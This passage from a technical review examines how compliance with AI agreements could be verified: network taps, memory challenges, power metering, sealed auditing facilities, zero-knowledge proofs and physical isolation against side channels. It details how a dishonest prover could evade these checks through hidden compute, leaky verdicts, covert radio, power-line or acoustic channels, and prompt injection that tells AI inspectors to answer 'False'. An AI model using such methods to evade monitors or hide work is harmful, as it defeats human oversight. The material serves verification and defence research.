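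They think reasonable limits would slow large-scale training by a prohibitive factor, such as 100. Their DiLoCo results suggest that the factor could be smaller. The ordinary training run would need about 80 minutes to move its 10 terabytes at 2 gigabytes per second. DiLoCo would need about 28 hours to move its 100 gigabytes at the proposed limit, about 20 times as long. Less frequent exchanges or better compression would reduce this factor further.

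A limit between groups also can't stop training that fits inside one group. LoRA sends less data than full training, and reinforcement learning is largely inference, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither. Their monitor is ordinary software on the prover's machines, and they acknowledge that a prover could easily fake its output. They mention that the engineering company Amodo has built a prototype that enforces the limit with separate network processors. That seems a better starting point for a verifier that doesn't trust the prover.

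### What the chips send each other

A tap on the cluster's internal links would copy some of the data that crosses them. A tap on the storage network would show which datasets and weights the cluster loads and when it saves checkpoints. A tap between accelerators would capture gradients, activations (the intermediate results of a model's calculations) and parts of the cache a model keeps for each conversation.

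The verifier needs the prover's declaration to interpret a captured tensor. For example, the prover might declare that a tensor captured by a tap is the output of layer 30 for one batch in training step 41,200. The auditing environment can then rerun that part of the step and compare the result with the captured tensor. Different weights or a different batch would almost certainly give different numbers, and Cankaya considers such tensors highly effective for identifying individual computations. If the prover can't explain where the tensor came from, the cluster may have been doing undeclared work.

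The links between accelerators carry far too much data to record in full. Cankaya therefore proposes recording random samples, perhaps with optical switches that connect one recorder to different links in turn. If undeclared work produced 1% of the traffic, 300 random samples would have a 95% chance of including some of it. Cankaya estimates that taps on the optical links between accelerators would cost 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the data centre, and taps on the storage network would cost 0.3% to 0.5%.

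The prover can't keep a copy of all this traffic either, so if the tap records only hashes, the prover has to recreate the sampled data bit for bit. If it can't, the tap has to store the samples themselves, and would then contain pieces of the prover's models and data that need strong protection.

Some traffic never reaches an optical link, because copper cables connect the chips inside many racks. A passive splitter can't copy the signals in copper. Tapping these cables would require help from the makers of the switches or other network chips, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could begin. Google connects more than 9,000 of its AI chips in a single pod, so a frontier training run could run inside one pod without sending any data through a tap between pods. Copper networks are also growing, which makes taps on the storage network and the outside links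 more important.

Even a complete record would be hard to interpret. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed it as an open research challenge to verify, from the data that accelerators exchanged, that the cluster ran only the claimed workload. Matching one tensor to the declaration confirms one piece of work, but the verifier would have to account for all the traffic to rule out undeclared work.

There has been some progress since then. The zero-knowledge protocol for training described earlier would match sampled calculations to messages between servers, but the varying layout of those messages is still an obstacle. Cankaya says early simulations of reproducing network traffic are promising but need further validation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two developers, Amodo and Ulyssean, have built prototypes of physical taps. The hardware for collecting the data may therefore be ready before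 the methods for interpreting it.

### What is in memory

A copy of a GPU's memory would reveal almost everything, including model weights and customers' conversations. A memory challenge avoids this by checking only whether the memory has room for anything undeclared. It works as follows:

1. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the memory that should be free. The data must be impossible to compress, and the prover must not be able to regenerate it from a short formula.
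2. At an unpredictable time, the verifier asks for randomly chosen pieces of the data, or for a hash that depends on them and on a new random number.
3. The verifier checks the answer and how long it took. A late answer suggests that the prover moved the data elsewhere to make room for something else.

Reading from a machine's own memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, compared with 1 to 2 microseconds for another machine's memory. A single read is too short to time over a network, so the verifier should time a long chain of reads in which each one determines the location of the next. A chain of a million reads would take at most 0.2 seconds locally and at least a second remotely. The verifier should challenge all the machines at the same time, because otherwise an idle machine could help another cheat.

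A verifier can also wipe a cluster by filling all of its memory and disks before a declared job begins, so that no hidden model can survive there from an earlier job. The wipe has to include the smaller memories in network cards and other devices if they are large enough to matter.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the challenge on an H100. They filled 60 gigabytes of its memory with random data and asked for hashes that required many scattered reads. The answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host machine's ordinary memory instead of the GPU's own. Running a 72-billion-weight language model on the same GPU pushed some of the random data out, and the delay was again visible.

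These tests compared the GPU's memory only with other memory in the same machine. Monfared and colleagues set no threshold for when an answer counts as late, and did not measure how often an honest prover would fail the test or a dishonest one would pass. The random data also takes up memory that declared work could use. On an 80-gigabyte GPU, the 60 gigabytes used in the experiment would leave only 20. Memory challenges therefore suit idle GPUs, or the memory that a declared model leaves unused.

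### Does the declared work add up?

Compute accounting compares the work a prover has declared with the work its chips could have done. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs can supply 24,000 GPU-hours in 24 hours. Suppose the verifier estimates from replays that the declared work needs 21,000. The other 3,000 GPU-hours could be idle time, breakdowns or a hidden job.

A dishonest prover might declare inefficient software so that the declared work seems to fill the whole cluster. To guard against this, the verifier has to know how efficiently the work could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as another open challenge.

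A power meter can help a verifier detect hidden work because every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a meter could miss on an A100 GPU. The meter can miss work because the energy per operation varies. An operation on 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on which numbers the GPU was multiplying. An additional operation on 8-bit integers used as little as 0.51 picojoules. A prover could run its declared work on numbers that need little energy, let the verifier assume that the work needed more, and use the difference for hidden work.

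Let h be the share of the GPU's capacity that the declared work uses. The hidden work, also as a share of capacity, can't exceed either of these limits:

energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

time limit = 2 × (1 − h)

The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about how much power the GPU uses apart from its calculations. The time limit has a factor of 2 because an A100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The worst case for the verifier is h = 0.42, where both limits are about 1.16. The GPU is then free 58% of the time, and the verifier can't rule out from the meter's readings that hidden 8-bit work fills all of that time.

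Cheating that well may be impossible in practice. In the most successful test by Kimpson and colleagues, the declared work used about 22% of the GPU's capacity and the hidden work another 41%, while the total energy matched that of an honest run.

The verifier can reduce the margin if it knows more. Each row of the table adds to the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it can't exclude |
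|---|---|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 116% of capacity |
| Energy needed for the declared work, from rerunning it at the prover's clock speed | 34% |
| Hidden work needs at least as much energy per operation as a tested 8-bit language-model component | 7.1% |
| The GPU is never in its coldest, lowest-power state | 5.9% |

The 34% figure depends on knowing the GPU's clock speed, which no verifier can yet measure reliably on a prover's machine. Without the clock speed, the margin stays at about 100%, even if the verifier reruns the declared work. The two lowest figures also depend on assumptions about what the prover is hiding. Kimpson and colleagues took all their measurements from the energy counters of individual A100s and give no limit for a whole data centre.

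Even a margin of 5.9% could conceal a large job. The data centre in the earlier example has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second. If the same percentage applied to the whole site, the operator could hide 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about 200 days. With a margin of 34%, it would take 34 days.

The verifier could also keep the spare capacity busy with computational puzzles. Monfared and colleagues tested puzzles that require a GPU to search for hashes or multiply large matrices. The answers took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU, and larger models caused longer delays. The puzzles use a lot of electricity and slow down legitimate work, so they would be best suited to GPUs that the prover declares idle.

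## How can secret records be examined without revealing them?

Replaying an exchange or a training step requires the prompts, weights and training data that the prover wants to keep secret. Harack and colleagues call this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some international agreements on AI. They assume the hard case, in which a treaty also covers secret military and intelligence uses of AI.

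There are two main ways to examine secret records without revealing them. Computers can read the records in a sealed facility that releases only a verdict, or the prover can supply a zero-knowledge proof that the records are in order. Such a facility has been proposed but not built, while zero-knowledge proofs already run in working software and are far faster than in 2024.

### One record in the auditing environment

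Suppose the verifier challenges the answer that model A gave at noon on 3 March. In Cankaya's draft, the record goes through four steps:

1. The verifier sends the hash into the facility through an optical fibre that carries light in one direction only. The sending end has a laser but no detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. The prover watches the fibre through splitters, and any light going the wrong way is a sign of an attack.
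2. The prover feeds in the recorded bytes, the matching entry in its manifest, and the details needed for a replay, such as the type of GPU and the batch size. Splitters give every computer in the facility the same input.
3. Each party's computer matches the bytes to the hash, has the exchange replayed and applies the rules. It might check that the model is on an approved list and that nobody used it for a forbidden purpose.
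4. The computers compare verdicts. If they agree that the record is fine, the facility might release nothing but the hash that the verifier sent in. If the record breaks a rule, the facility can release the hashes of the offending data, but not the data.

The verdict leaves through the same arrangement of splitters and relays that carries hashes out of the gateway, so the prover sees everything the verifier receives.

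Cankaya recommends at least three small clusters in the facility, one for the prover, one for the verifier and one for a third party. Their parts should come from different suppliers, and they should share as little code as possible, so that a single flaw does not affect all of them. If the prover's and verifier's clusters produce different results, the third gives investigators a first hint about which one is wrong.

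The auditing facility has to be much more secure than the cluster it inspects. A few bits leaked from the prover's cluster are unlikely to make hidden work worthwhile. But in the facility, the verifier's own programmable machines handle the prover's weights and customer data, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even fewer than ten bits could matter. The facility could be as small as three server racks, which are easier to guard than a whole data centre.

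Where to put the facility that examines the records is an open question. With one in each of the prover's data centres, no secret data has to leave the building, even in encrypted form, but each additional facility is another place where secrets could leak. A few shared facilities would be easier to guard, but the prover would have to send its records to them. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre that would run privacy-preserving checks, together with simple verification hardware in ordinary data centres.

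### Replay on a machine that nobody trusts

A computer simple enough for a government to trust completely is too slow to run a large model. Cankaya therefore divides the job between two machines. The executor, a fast machine with ordinary AI chips, does the calculation. The instructor, a small, simple computer, holds the result that the prover claimed and compares it with the executor's result. The instructor gives the executor the inputs but never the claimed result.

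Suppose the prover ran a model that needs less compute than model A, saved a block of numbers from inside it, and claims that the block came from model A. Suppose the prover has also sabotaged the verifier's executor. If the executor had access to the claimed numbers, it could return them without calculating anything, and the instructor would find a perfect match. Without access, it can either run model A, which exposes the lie, or return guesses, which have practically no chance of matching thousands of numbers.

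This protection conflicts with the fast way of replaying an exchange, which requires giving the executor the recorded answer. The executor could then invent scores that favour that answer. The instructor could instead have the executor write the answer from scratch, but that is slower and requires exact replay. Or the instructor could compare numbers that the executor has not seen, such as the saved block in the example, but the prover would have to save them during the original run.

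The prover also supplies the inputs, so it could try to hide the expected result in them, for example in an unused settings field. The instructor should therefore pass on only the fields that the replay needs.

Cankaya's closest precedent is TrustGuard, a research design in which a small trusted chip repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic and holds back its output until the results match. The prototype checking chip took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, short enough that formally proving it correct is realistic. TrustGuard relies on one chip that everyone trusts, but in the auditing environment each party has its own.

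### What a verdict gives away

Even a pass-or-fail result can leak information. The verifier's computer has access to the prover's secrets, and the verifier may have built it to send them out. It could send a 1 by falsely reporting a mismatch and a 0 by reporting the same result as the other computers. Each check would then leak one bit, so at 3,200 checks a day, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in less than two hours.

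As with the gateway's alarms, the remedy is an agreed limit on faults. Suppose the parties tolerate three a day. The verifier's computer can choose which checks fail as well as how many, so the number of messages it can send in a day is the number of ways to pick up to three checks out of 3,200:

1 + 3,200 + 5,118,400 + 5,456,214,400 ≈ 5.5 billion

The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 32, so three faults can leak about 32 bits in total, rather than one bit each. The table compares this budget with three others.

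| What leaves the facility | Maximum leak per day | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict on each check, with no limit on faults | 3,200 bits | under 2 hours |
| A verdict on each check, with at most three faults a day | 32 bits | 8 days |
| One verdict a day on all the checks together | 1 bit | 256 days |
| One verdict a day, with at most one failure in 30 days | 0.17 bits | over 4 years |

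All three limited budgets protect the weights. Even at 32 bits a day, a one-terabyte model would take almost 700 million years to leak. But short secrets are much harder to protect, so the prover should keep encryption keys out of the records where it can or replace them before an audit.

The strictest budget works only if honest machines rarely fail a check. If one honest check in 10,000 fails, about eight days in a 30-day month will include a failure, so the parties can't limit failures to one. They would have to make the equipment more reliable before reducing the leak. The verifier also can't learn from a single daily verdict which record failed.

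The parties also have to agree on the questions. A verifier who could run any program in the facility could ask for the first bit of the weights, then the second, and so on, and get correct answers from every computer. In Cankaya's design, an instructor can check that both parties have signed a program before it runs. The prover still has to read each program carefully enough to notice a question that would reveal the weights.

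A refusal can also reveal information, even in a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) explains that in some systems, rounding differences occasionally prevent an honest prover from producing a proof. Whether this happens depends on hidden numbers inside the model, so someone who sends enough requests can learn about the model from the failures alone. In an auditing environment, refusals should count towards the same budget as faults. Otherwise the prover could refuse whenever a record was incriminating.

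### Information barriers for warheads

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. A warhead's radiation can help show that it is genuine, but a full measurement could also reveal how the warhead works. Arms-control researchers therefore developed information barriers, which analyse the measurement and show the inspector only the conclusion.

Cankaya cites two systems that read secret data and release a single answer. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and gives inspectors only a go or no-go answer. TRIS uses custom hardware that performs one specific operation on a compressed radiation spectrum in an isolated environment. Neither shows that two rivals can be sure the machine does nothing else. A review that Cankaya quotes found no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

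An information barrier differs from an AI auditing environment in several ways. The barrier does one fixed calculation on a small amount of data, so its hardware can be very simple. The auditing environment has to run models with hundreds of billions of weights, and its software has to change as the rules change. It also has to work much more often. Cankaya expects it to screen millions of workloads a day, and at that rate small leaks add up.

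The AI inspector does have one advantage over a warhead inspector, who has to worry that the object in front of the detector is not the one the other side declared. In an AI audit, the gateway hashes the record when it crosses the cable, so the prover can't substitute another one later.

### AI inspectors

Comparing hashes is enough to check whether a model is on an approved list, but checking whether a conversation helped someone plan a fraud takes judgement. A person who read thousands of secret conversations a day to make such judgements would learn what is in them. Cankaya therefore suggests that AI models read the records inside the facility.

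Agentic Witnessing, a design the draft cites, has a language model read private files and answer only True, False, Unsure or Error. Each answer can carry at most two bits, so 3,200 answers a day could leak at most 800 bytes. An auditing environment would replace the trusted execution environment that the design relies on. Hausenloy and Li built another inspector by giving readings of a chip's power use, temperature and activity to Anthropic's Claude, which judged whether the chip was training or answering requests and gave its confidence level and the signals that supported its verdict.

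When most records are compliant, even a low false-alarm rate can make most of an inspector's flags wrong. Suppose one record in 1,000 breaks the rules, and the inspector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the compliant ones. In a sample of 3,200, the inspector would flag about three records correctly and 32 wrongly, so about 11 in 12 flags would be false. The flags would be useful only with a much lower false-alarm rate or a second, more careful check of the flagged records.

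The prover or its customers may also try to manipulate the inspector by writing instructions into a conversation that tell the inspector to answer False, a technique known as prompt injection. Agentic Witnessing names this threat, and Cankaya treats robustness against it as an open research question. The parties' three clusters offer little protection, because they have to reach identical verdicts and so would presumably run the same inspector. A conversation that fools one copy will fool them all. The prover may also have its own copy to test attacks on, because it has to approve the software.

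The best defence is probably to keep old records open to challenge, so that the prover's trick also has to work on later inspectors. The inspector's answer should also be treated as a reason to investigate, not as a final verdict. Anthropic was similarly cautious with Clio, a system that summarises how customers use Claude. Cankaya notes that Anthropic deliberately did not connect it to automated enforcement.

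### Living with false alarms

Critics could object that no agreement would survive frequent false alarms. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. To address this, the draft proposes an agreed error rate and stepwise investigation.

Checks that allow for an agreed error rate can still work well against large-scale cheating. If one in 10,000 checks of honest records fails, an honest prover will have about ten failures a month at 3,200 checks a day. Suppose the parties treat 20 failures in a month as serious. If failures are independent, an honest prover would reach 20 about once in 40 years. A prover who falsified one record in 1,000 would have over 100 failures in the first month. One who falsified only one in 10,000 would have about 19 a month, with a 46% chance of reaching 20 in any given month and an 84%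 chance of doing so within three months.

Honest failures are not always independent. A faulty software update could cause thousands at once, so even a very high count does not prove cheating. A prover who needs only one false record can also hide it among the ten honest failures, so someone has to examine each failure individually.

If a replay fails, the first step could be to repeat it on another machine. If the second replay passes, the fault was probably in the first. If it also fails, the error is in the record, and the pattern of mismatches may help explain the cause. A momentary fault in one of the prover's chips would usually spoil one part of one answer, whereas a cheaper model would cause mismatches throughout that answer and in many others. If the cause is still unclear, the prover could show the third party more of the record.

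However, each further step reveals more. A verifier could fake mismatches to force the prover to open its records, so the parties need to limit both how many investigations the verifier can demand and how many failures they tolerate.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency compares a state's nuclear reports with what the agency's inspectors find and with other information, such as news and trade data, and draws conclusions about once a year. An AI verifier could likewise compare failed replays with power readings, memory challenges and the number of chips the prover has bought. This would make a false accusation less likely, but yearly conclusions could come too late if the prover is training a dangerous model.

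### Proofs without a shared facility

Zero-knowledge proofs need no shared facility, but they have been slow. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove that a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for the version with 7 billion weights.

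Even that could be fast enough for random checks. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of a 200,000-GPU cluster, could produce about 10,800 such proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the exchanges broke the rules.

Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a system that runs on a single workstation-class GPU. The table uses Solberg's comparison of the three systems.

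| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5 |
| Weights | 13 billion | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 32 billion |
| Tokens | 2,048 | 24 × 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Time | 803 s | 223 s | 92.5 s |
| Time per token and weight used (trillionths of a second) | 30.2 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

The newer systems used faster GPUs, which accounts for part of the improvement. Both also take far less time than the 14-hour proof in *Seal, Then Sample*. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference itself. Song gives a factor of 71 to 93 for FlashProve. Pogorelec (2026) reports 70 to 95 in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

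Proving every request would be too expensive, but a sample is cheap enough to prove. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove 3,200 short exchanges in a little over eight hours. With Sable, each 4,096-token exchange takes about 6.4 cents of GPU time, so 3,200 would cost about $205. Cost is therefore no longer the main objection to using proofs in audits, at least for models of this size.

### What the proofs leave out

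A FlashProve proof normally checks only the token that follows a stretch of text. According to Solberg, an optional setting checks every token of an answer by a looser standard, but FlashProve does not check random sampling, and it accepts an answer that the provider has cut short. Sable checks every token, the random choices and where the answer stops.

Like the early systems for proving training, both prove a whole-number version of the model, whose output often differs from the original's. FlashProve's most likely next token differs from the 16-bit model's in 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. For Sable and Qwen2.5, the figure is about 14%. If such differences occurred at random in 6.8% of positions, fewer than one in 1,000 answers of 100 tokens would match throughout. A prover would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, and Solberg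 built software that does this. With 32 simultaneous requests, it generated text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version, and the model predicted text slightly less well than the original.

Song instead tries to prove the original calculation by checking random parts of it and allowing for normal rounding. In tests on five models, the method accepted all of about 3.8 million honestly computed pieces of the calculation. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. That may be acceptable to a customer checking whether a company has swapped in a cheaper model, but it makes the method useless against a prover who hides messages in its choice of words. Song has also not yet completed the argument that the fastest version hides everything it should.

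Proofs also differ in how much they hide. zkLLM hides the weights but makes the model's architecture public, including the number of layers. Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a closed model completely. At 3,200 proofs a day, that would take six days, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment to a model can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. At 3,200 proofs a day in full batches of 24, a commitment would last about 14 years. The paper that reports the 388-second measurement also offers a protocol that produces its evidence in milliseconds, but that evidence includes some of the weights.

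Secrecy can also protect a dishonest prover. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that a proof of this kind shows that some set of weights matches the commitment and produced the answer, but not that the weights make a good model. A prover could commit to weights that make most of the calculation trivial, avoid much of the computation, and still produce valid proofs. The verifier therefore has to connect the commitment to a model that somebody has tested.

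FlashProve and Sable are mainly useful to customers, who already know the request and the answer. An outside verifier should see neither, so the proof would have to hide both and show that one of the gateway's hashes was computed from them. Proving the link to the hash might take little compute. In Solberg's tests, proving one step of the BLAKE3 hash function took a few millionths of a second, and each step covers up to 64 bytes. The gateway would have to use BLAKE3 too.

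Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify rules on the pace of AI development. For rules about content, the prover could run an agreed AI inspector on the hidden record and prove the inspector's output. Sable could not do this without revealing something about the record, and FlashProve's 1,024-token limit is too low for many conversations. Until a system can handle long secret records, judging their content will require an auditing environment.

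## How far does physical isolation limit side channels?

Commitments, replays and sealed audits are of little use if data can get around the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues assume it can't and leave others to ensure this. But a cluster's memory emits radio waves, its power cables carry traces of what the chips are doing, and its cooling pipes conduct sound. *Side Channels*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on computer security, calls an accidental leak of this kind a side channel and a deliberate one a covert channel.

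How much physical isolation helps depends on who is trying to get information out. It can probably limit the data that the prover exchanges with its own cluster without going through the gateway to a very low rate, though nobody has shown this in a real data centre. It also helps stop the verifier's equipment from leaking the prover's secrets, but in that case even a very low rate is too much. It does almost nothing to stop outsiders from inferring customers' secrets from encrypted traffic or from a machine they share with those customers.

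### What encrypted traffic gives away

A cluster that serves customers has to send them answers, and anyone along the route can observe the packets. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets. Chat services usually send an answer in small pieces as the model generates it, so the packet sizes roughly follow the lengths of the words.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked each of 28 commercial models whether money laundering is legal, in 100 different wordings, and mixed these questions with more than 11,000 unrelated ones. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering questions from the encrypted answers. For 17 of the models, they project that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. The projection extrapolates from much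 smaller tests, so a real eavesdropper would probably raise some false alarms.

Three defences only partly protected GPT-4o mini. Padding the packets with random text reduced the classifier's score, which reflects both missed conversations and false alarms, from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time reduced it from 98.2% to 94.8%. Adding fake packets reduced it from 98.1% to 93.3%, but doubled or tripled the traffic. For most other models, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. OpenAI and Microsoft have since introduced padding, which McDonald and Bar Or think probably makes the attack impractical for now.

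A later study, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez et al., 2026), identified with 97.7% accuracy which of ten models had produced an answer, and with 76.7% accuracy which of six kinds of request the customer had made. When several AI agents worked on a task together, their traffic revealed with up to 90.7% accuracy which of ten kinds of task it was. These tests were easier than real eavesdropping. The classifier chose from a fixed list it had trained on, and the models were small open ones. *NetEcho* (2025) aims to recover the conversations themselves by estimating token lengths from packet sizes.

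The gateway would make eavesdropping a little harder because it releases packets on a fixed schedule, which blurs their timing. But packet sizes alone were enough for most of McDonald and Bar Or's classifiers. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time so that the verifier can't guess what the hashes stand for. This would also make eavesdropping harder, but it would not prevent it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent about 18 tokens at a time, and the best classifier still scored 84%.

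If a treaty covered military AI, a rival's intelligence service could learn something about the prover's work from the size and timing of packets on cables outside the building, without going near the verification equipment. Making all packets the same size and sending them at a constant rate would give strong protection but use a lot of extra bandwidth.

### Neighbours on the same machine

Cloud companies often rent parts of one machine to different customers. NVIDIA's GPUs can be split into partitions meant to be isolated from one another. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports a leak between partitions on the GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU in one module. The GPU counts how often it uses each area of the processor's memory and moves busy areas closer, and all the partitions share the counters.

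Two cooperating programs in different partitions could exchange about 8,500 bits per second this way, with 1.5% of the bits wrong. A related leak let a spy identify a neighbour's language model with about 90% accuracy and estimate the length of its prompts to within five tokens on average. NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leaked information is coarse and customers who don't trust one another don't share its NVLink connections. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink connection.

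Customers with separate GPUs in the same server are better protected, but information can still leak between them. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) timed one GPU's reads from the server's main memory, which slow down when another GPU is using that memory heavily. Cooperating programs could exchange only 20 bits per second this way. But one customer could estimate the length of answers from another customer's model very accurately and, if that model's refusals are short, tell whether it had refused a request.

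The attack worked about two thirds of the times the neighbour restarted its model, and only if the model constantly moved data to main memory. A common production set-up, which moved data in bursts, leaked nothing measurable. When Song and colleagues put the two customers on separate memory controllers, the signal almost disappeared.

A cluster's outer walls don't affect either attack, because the spy is already inside. The remedy is to stop sharing the hardware. Shared hardware matters to a verifier who relies on partitions to keep declared and undeclared work apart, since a hidden program could pass its results to an approved one in the next partition. The results would still have to leave through the gateway, but as part of declared traffic.

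Customers can also spy on one another by timing the service's responses. Many services save the intermediate results for a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts with the same words, so an unusually fast answer suggests that somebody has already sent those words. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) describes two attacks that reconstruct other people's prompts from these timing differences. Physical isolation doesn't prevent such attacks, because the attacker is an ordinary customer who sends prompts through the gateway. To prevent them, the service has to restrict which customers share saved results.

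### The Shannon–Hartley limit

Hidden signals sent by the prover are a different problem, because both the sender and the receiver want the message to get through. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveys the routes such signals could take and proposes defences. The survey is by Cankaya and covers a weakness in Cankaya's own design, so an independent survey would be valuable.

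The survey starts from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which any signal can carry information through noise:

C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and SNR is the signal power divided by the noise power. A band of 10,000 hertz can carry 10,000 bits per second if the signal is as strong as the noise, and about 66,600 if the signal is 100 times as strong.

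A signal weaker than the noise can still carry information, only more slowly. Suppose the verifier wants to hold a channel with a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz to 1 kilobit per second. Then

log₂(1 + SNR) = 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.000001

SNR = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.00000069

The signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, or about 62 decibels (dB) below it. Every 10 dB is a factor of ten.

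The formula also explains why some channels can't carry much data, however clever the prover is. Magnetic fields can pass through metal walls that stop radio waves, but only at low frequencies. *ODINI* (2018) calculated that such fields could carry 30 to 300 bits per second in a 50-hertz band, within 1.5 metres of a desktop computer or server. MIRI leaves magnetic and thermal channels out of its defences because their capacity is so low.

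Although the theorem is certain, the numbers a verifier puts into it are not. To calculate the SNR, the verifier has to know how strong a signal the prover could send undetected. If the prover has hidden a better transmitter than the verifier thinks possible, the real capacity is higher than calculated.

### Rates in the laboratory

Several experiments sent data from computers with no added hardware. *BitJabber* (2020) used radio waves from ordinary memory chips, *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) used those from a monitor cable, and *PowerHammer* (2018) used changes in a computer's power consumption. Jiang and Wright (2017), in *Indoor airborne ultrasonic wireless communication using OFDM methods*, built special ultrasonic equipment to measure how much data sound can carry through air. The table also includes results that MIRI collected for metal and water.

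| Medium | Distance or barrier | Bits per second | Special hardware at the sender? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from memory chips | Point-blank | 300,000 | No | *BitJabber* |
| Radio from memory chips | 15 cm of concrete | 100,000 | No | MIRI |
| Radio from a monitor cable | 40–132 m | 180–21,600 | No | *TEMPEST-LoRa* |
| Magnetic field | 1.5 m, through a metal cage | 40 | No | MIRI |
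| Power line | The computer's own cable | 1,000 | No | *PowerHammer* |
| Power line | The floor's electrical panel | 10 | No | *PowerHammer* |
| Sound in air | 0.7 m | 800,000 | Yes | Jiang and Wright |
| Sound in air | 11 m | 45,000 | Yes | Jiang and Wright |
| Sound in metal | 63.5 mm of steel | 17,370,000 | Yes | MIRI |
| Sound in metal and fluid | Two 5 mm steel plates, 100 mm apart | 19,200 | Yes | MIRI |
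| Sound in metal and water | A layer of water between steel | 4,000,000 | Yes | MIRI |

A hidden transmitter in a data centre might do much better or much worse than these figures. The BitJabber tests used DDR3, an older type of memory, and MIRI reports that an ordinary metal computer case cut their range to about 3 metres. Rack servers rarely have a monitor attached. The fastest results in metal required clean, flat surfaces and a layer of gel. But household modems already send several megabits per second through power lines, so a prover who can hide extra hardware is not limited to the 1,000 bits per second of an unmodified computer.

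The evidence for cooling water as a channel is the weakest. In the experiments, sound travelled across a layer of water, not along a pipe from one rack to another. MIRI also estimates that an electrical signal in the water could carry hundreds of kilobits per second over 2 metres, but nobody has checked this calculation by experiment.

Optical fibre is harder to dismiss as a side channel because it is thinner than a millimetre and a builder could hide it in almost any solid object. Fibre can also pick up vibrations over kilometres, and MIRI expects that purpose-built equipment could receive megabits per second this way.

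### Layers of defence

MIRI's example design puts a sheet-metal enclosure around eight racks, each with 72 GPUs. At the frequency used in the BitJabber tests, radio waves lose almost all their power within a few hundredths of a millimetre of steel, so the weak points are the openings for air, cables and water. The design runs each of the three through a duct with at least two right-angled bends.

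Inside the enclosure, a jammer emits radio noise that the prover can't predict. The verifier knows the exact noise, so its sensor can subtract it and detect hidden signals. According to MIRI, researchers have used ordinary radio equipment to suppress a jammer's noise by 39 dB in this way. The jammer can also pause briefly, without warning, while the sensor checks for signals. A prover who transmits strongly enough to get through the noise risks setting off an alarm.

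MIRI's calculation multiplies the effects of shielding and jamming. For example, 40 dB of shielding and a jammer 22 dB stronger than the hidden signal would together give the required 62 dB. This works for a signal between racks if there is metal between them and the jammer's noise reaches the receiving rack. It works less well for a receiver outside the enclosure, because the enclosure weakens the jammer's noise along with the signal. Some enclosures built to the US government specification NSA 94-106 weaken radio signals by 100 dB, but they don't have to let through the air, power and fibres that eight AI racks need.

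Filters on the power cables block fast signals, but they have to let mains current through, and commercial ones usually leave a band of several kilohertz open. If that band is 10 kilohertz wide and the signal is as strong as the noise, the 64 power cables of an eight-rack unit could together carry 640 kilobits per second. MIRI expects that adding noise and listening for signals would reduce the rate to tens of bits per second per cable. At 50 bits per second each, the 64 cables would still carry 3.2 kilobits per second, a large part of the total leak MIRI is willing to accept.

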